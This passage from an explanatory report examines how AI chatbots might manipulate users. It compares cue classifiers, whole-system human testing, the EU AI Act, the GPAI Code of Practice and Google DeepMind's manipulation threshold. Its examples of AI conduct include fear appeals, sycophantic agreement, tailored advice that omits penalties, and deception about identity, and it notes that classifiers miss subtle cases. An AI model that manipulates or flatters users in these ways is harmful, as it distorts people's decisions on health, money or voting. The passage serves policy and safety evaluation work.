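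A second approach is to search a model's replies for manipulative cues. Jigsaw, a technology group within Google, has trained language models to detect fearmongering, scapegoating and alienation. Developers can use such classifiers to block manipulative replies or penalise them during training. El-Sayed and colleagues caution that human raters may miss manipulation or even reward it, for instance when it is sycophantic.

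Classifiers are much better suited to fear appeals than to the other three combinations. A tailored recommendation that omits a penalty contains no suspicious words, and neither does the fortieth consecutive message that sides with the user. Dense false claims need a fact-checker. Even where classifiers work, more frequent cues have not reliably meant more persuasion, so a drop in the number of cues is evidence of less process harm but only weak evidence of less influence.

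The third approach is to test the whole system on people, with its memory, instructions and interface in place. Akbulut and colleagues argue that tests on simulated users cannot replace this, because manipulation succeeds only if a real person changes their view. A whole-system test captures interactions between features that nobody thought to look for. But it is slow and expensive, researchers cannot ethically let it cause serious harm, and its results may be out of date once the operator changes the prompt. Researchers also cannot explain a bad result unless they switch features on and off.

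Each of these approaches suits a different part of the problem. A direct ban makes sense for deception about identity, which is wrong whatever its effect. Classifiers can monitor millions of conversations that no human will read. But for a product that has memory and gives advice on health, money or voting, only a test under real conditions of use can show how much its combined features influence people.

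### How laws and companies define the risk

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned harmful manipulation and the harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities since February 2025, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page still lists both among nine prohibited practices. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The EU also has a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). According to an outline by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code says these developers must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

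Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a "critical capability level" for manipulation, a threshold above which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. The company introduced the level in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025), and version 3.1, from April 2026, still labels it exploratory.

| Document | What counts as harmful manipulation | Harm required | Treatment of combinations |
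|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5 of the AI Act | Manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort behaviour by impairing a person's ability to make an informed decision | Significant harm, actual or likely | Not mentioned, though the test concerns what the system does to people |
| *Code of Practice for GPAI* | Strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting | A significant impact on the EU market that can spread at scale | Recognised in general terms |
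| Google DeepMind | The ability to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings | Additional harm at severe scale | Not broken down by feature, but tests also cover systems that people are likely to build with the model |

The code comes closest to addressing combinations. It defines a source of risk as a factor that might create risk "alone or in combination with other factors", and its list of sources includes the ability to persuade, a tendency to produce misinformation, the number of users and the vulnerability of the setting. It also singles out multi-turn conversations and influence that people cannot detect. But it gives no method for judging whether combining memory with flattery, for example, is riskier than either alone.

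Akbulut and colleagues note that Article 5 and the code both define manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. A chatbot that shamed someone into a healthier diet would cause process harm but probably not break the ban. They prefer to test for process harm too, partly because developers can observe a model's behaviour before release and manipulative behaviour may help predict harmful outcomes.

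Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models. An amendment to the AI Act, in effect since 27 July, postponed many duties for high-risk systems but kept those for general-purpose models. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* reports that the amendment also gave the EU's AI Office sole supervision of certain systems built on these models. This could make it easier to examine a finished product and not just the model inside it.

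Two of the four combinations still fit these definitions poorly. A small open model trained to persuade would probably fall outside the code, which covers only the most capable models, although Article 5 could apply to a product built with it. Google DeepMind's threshold concerns misuse, so it does not naturally cover unintended harm from a companion chatbot that remembers its user and agrees a little too often.
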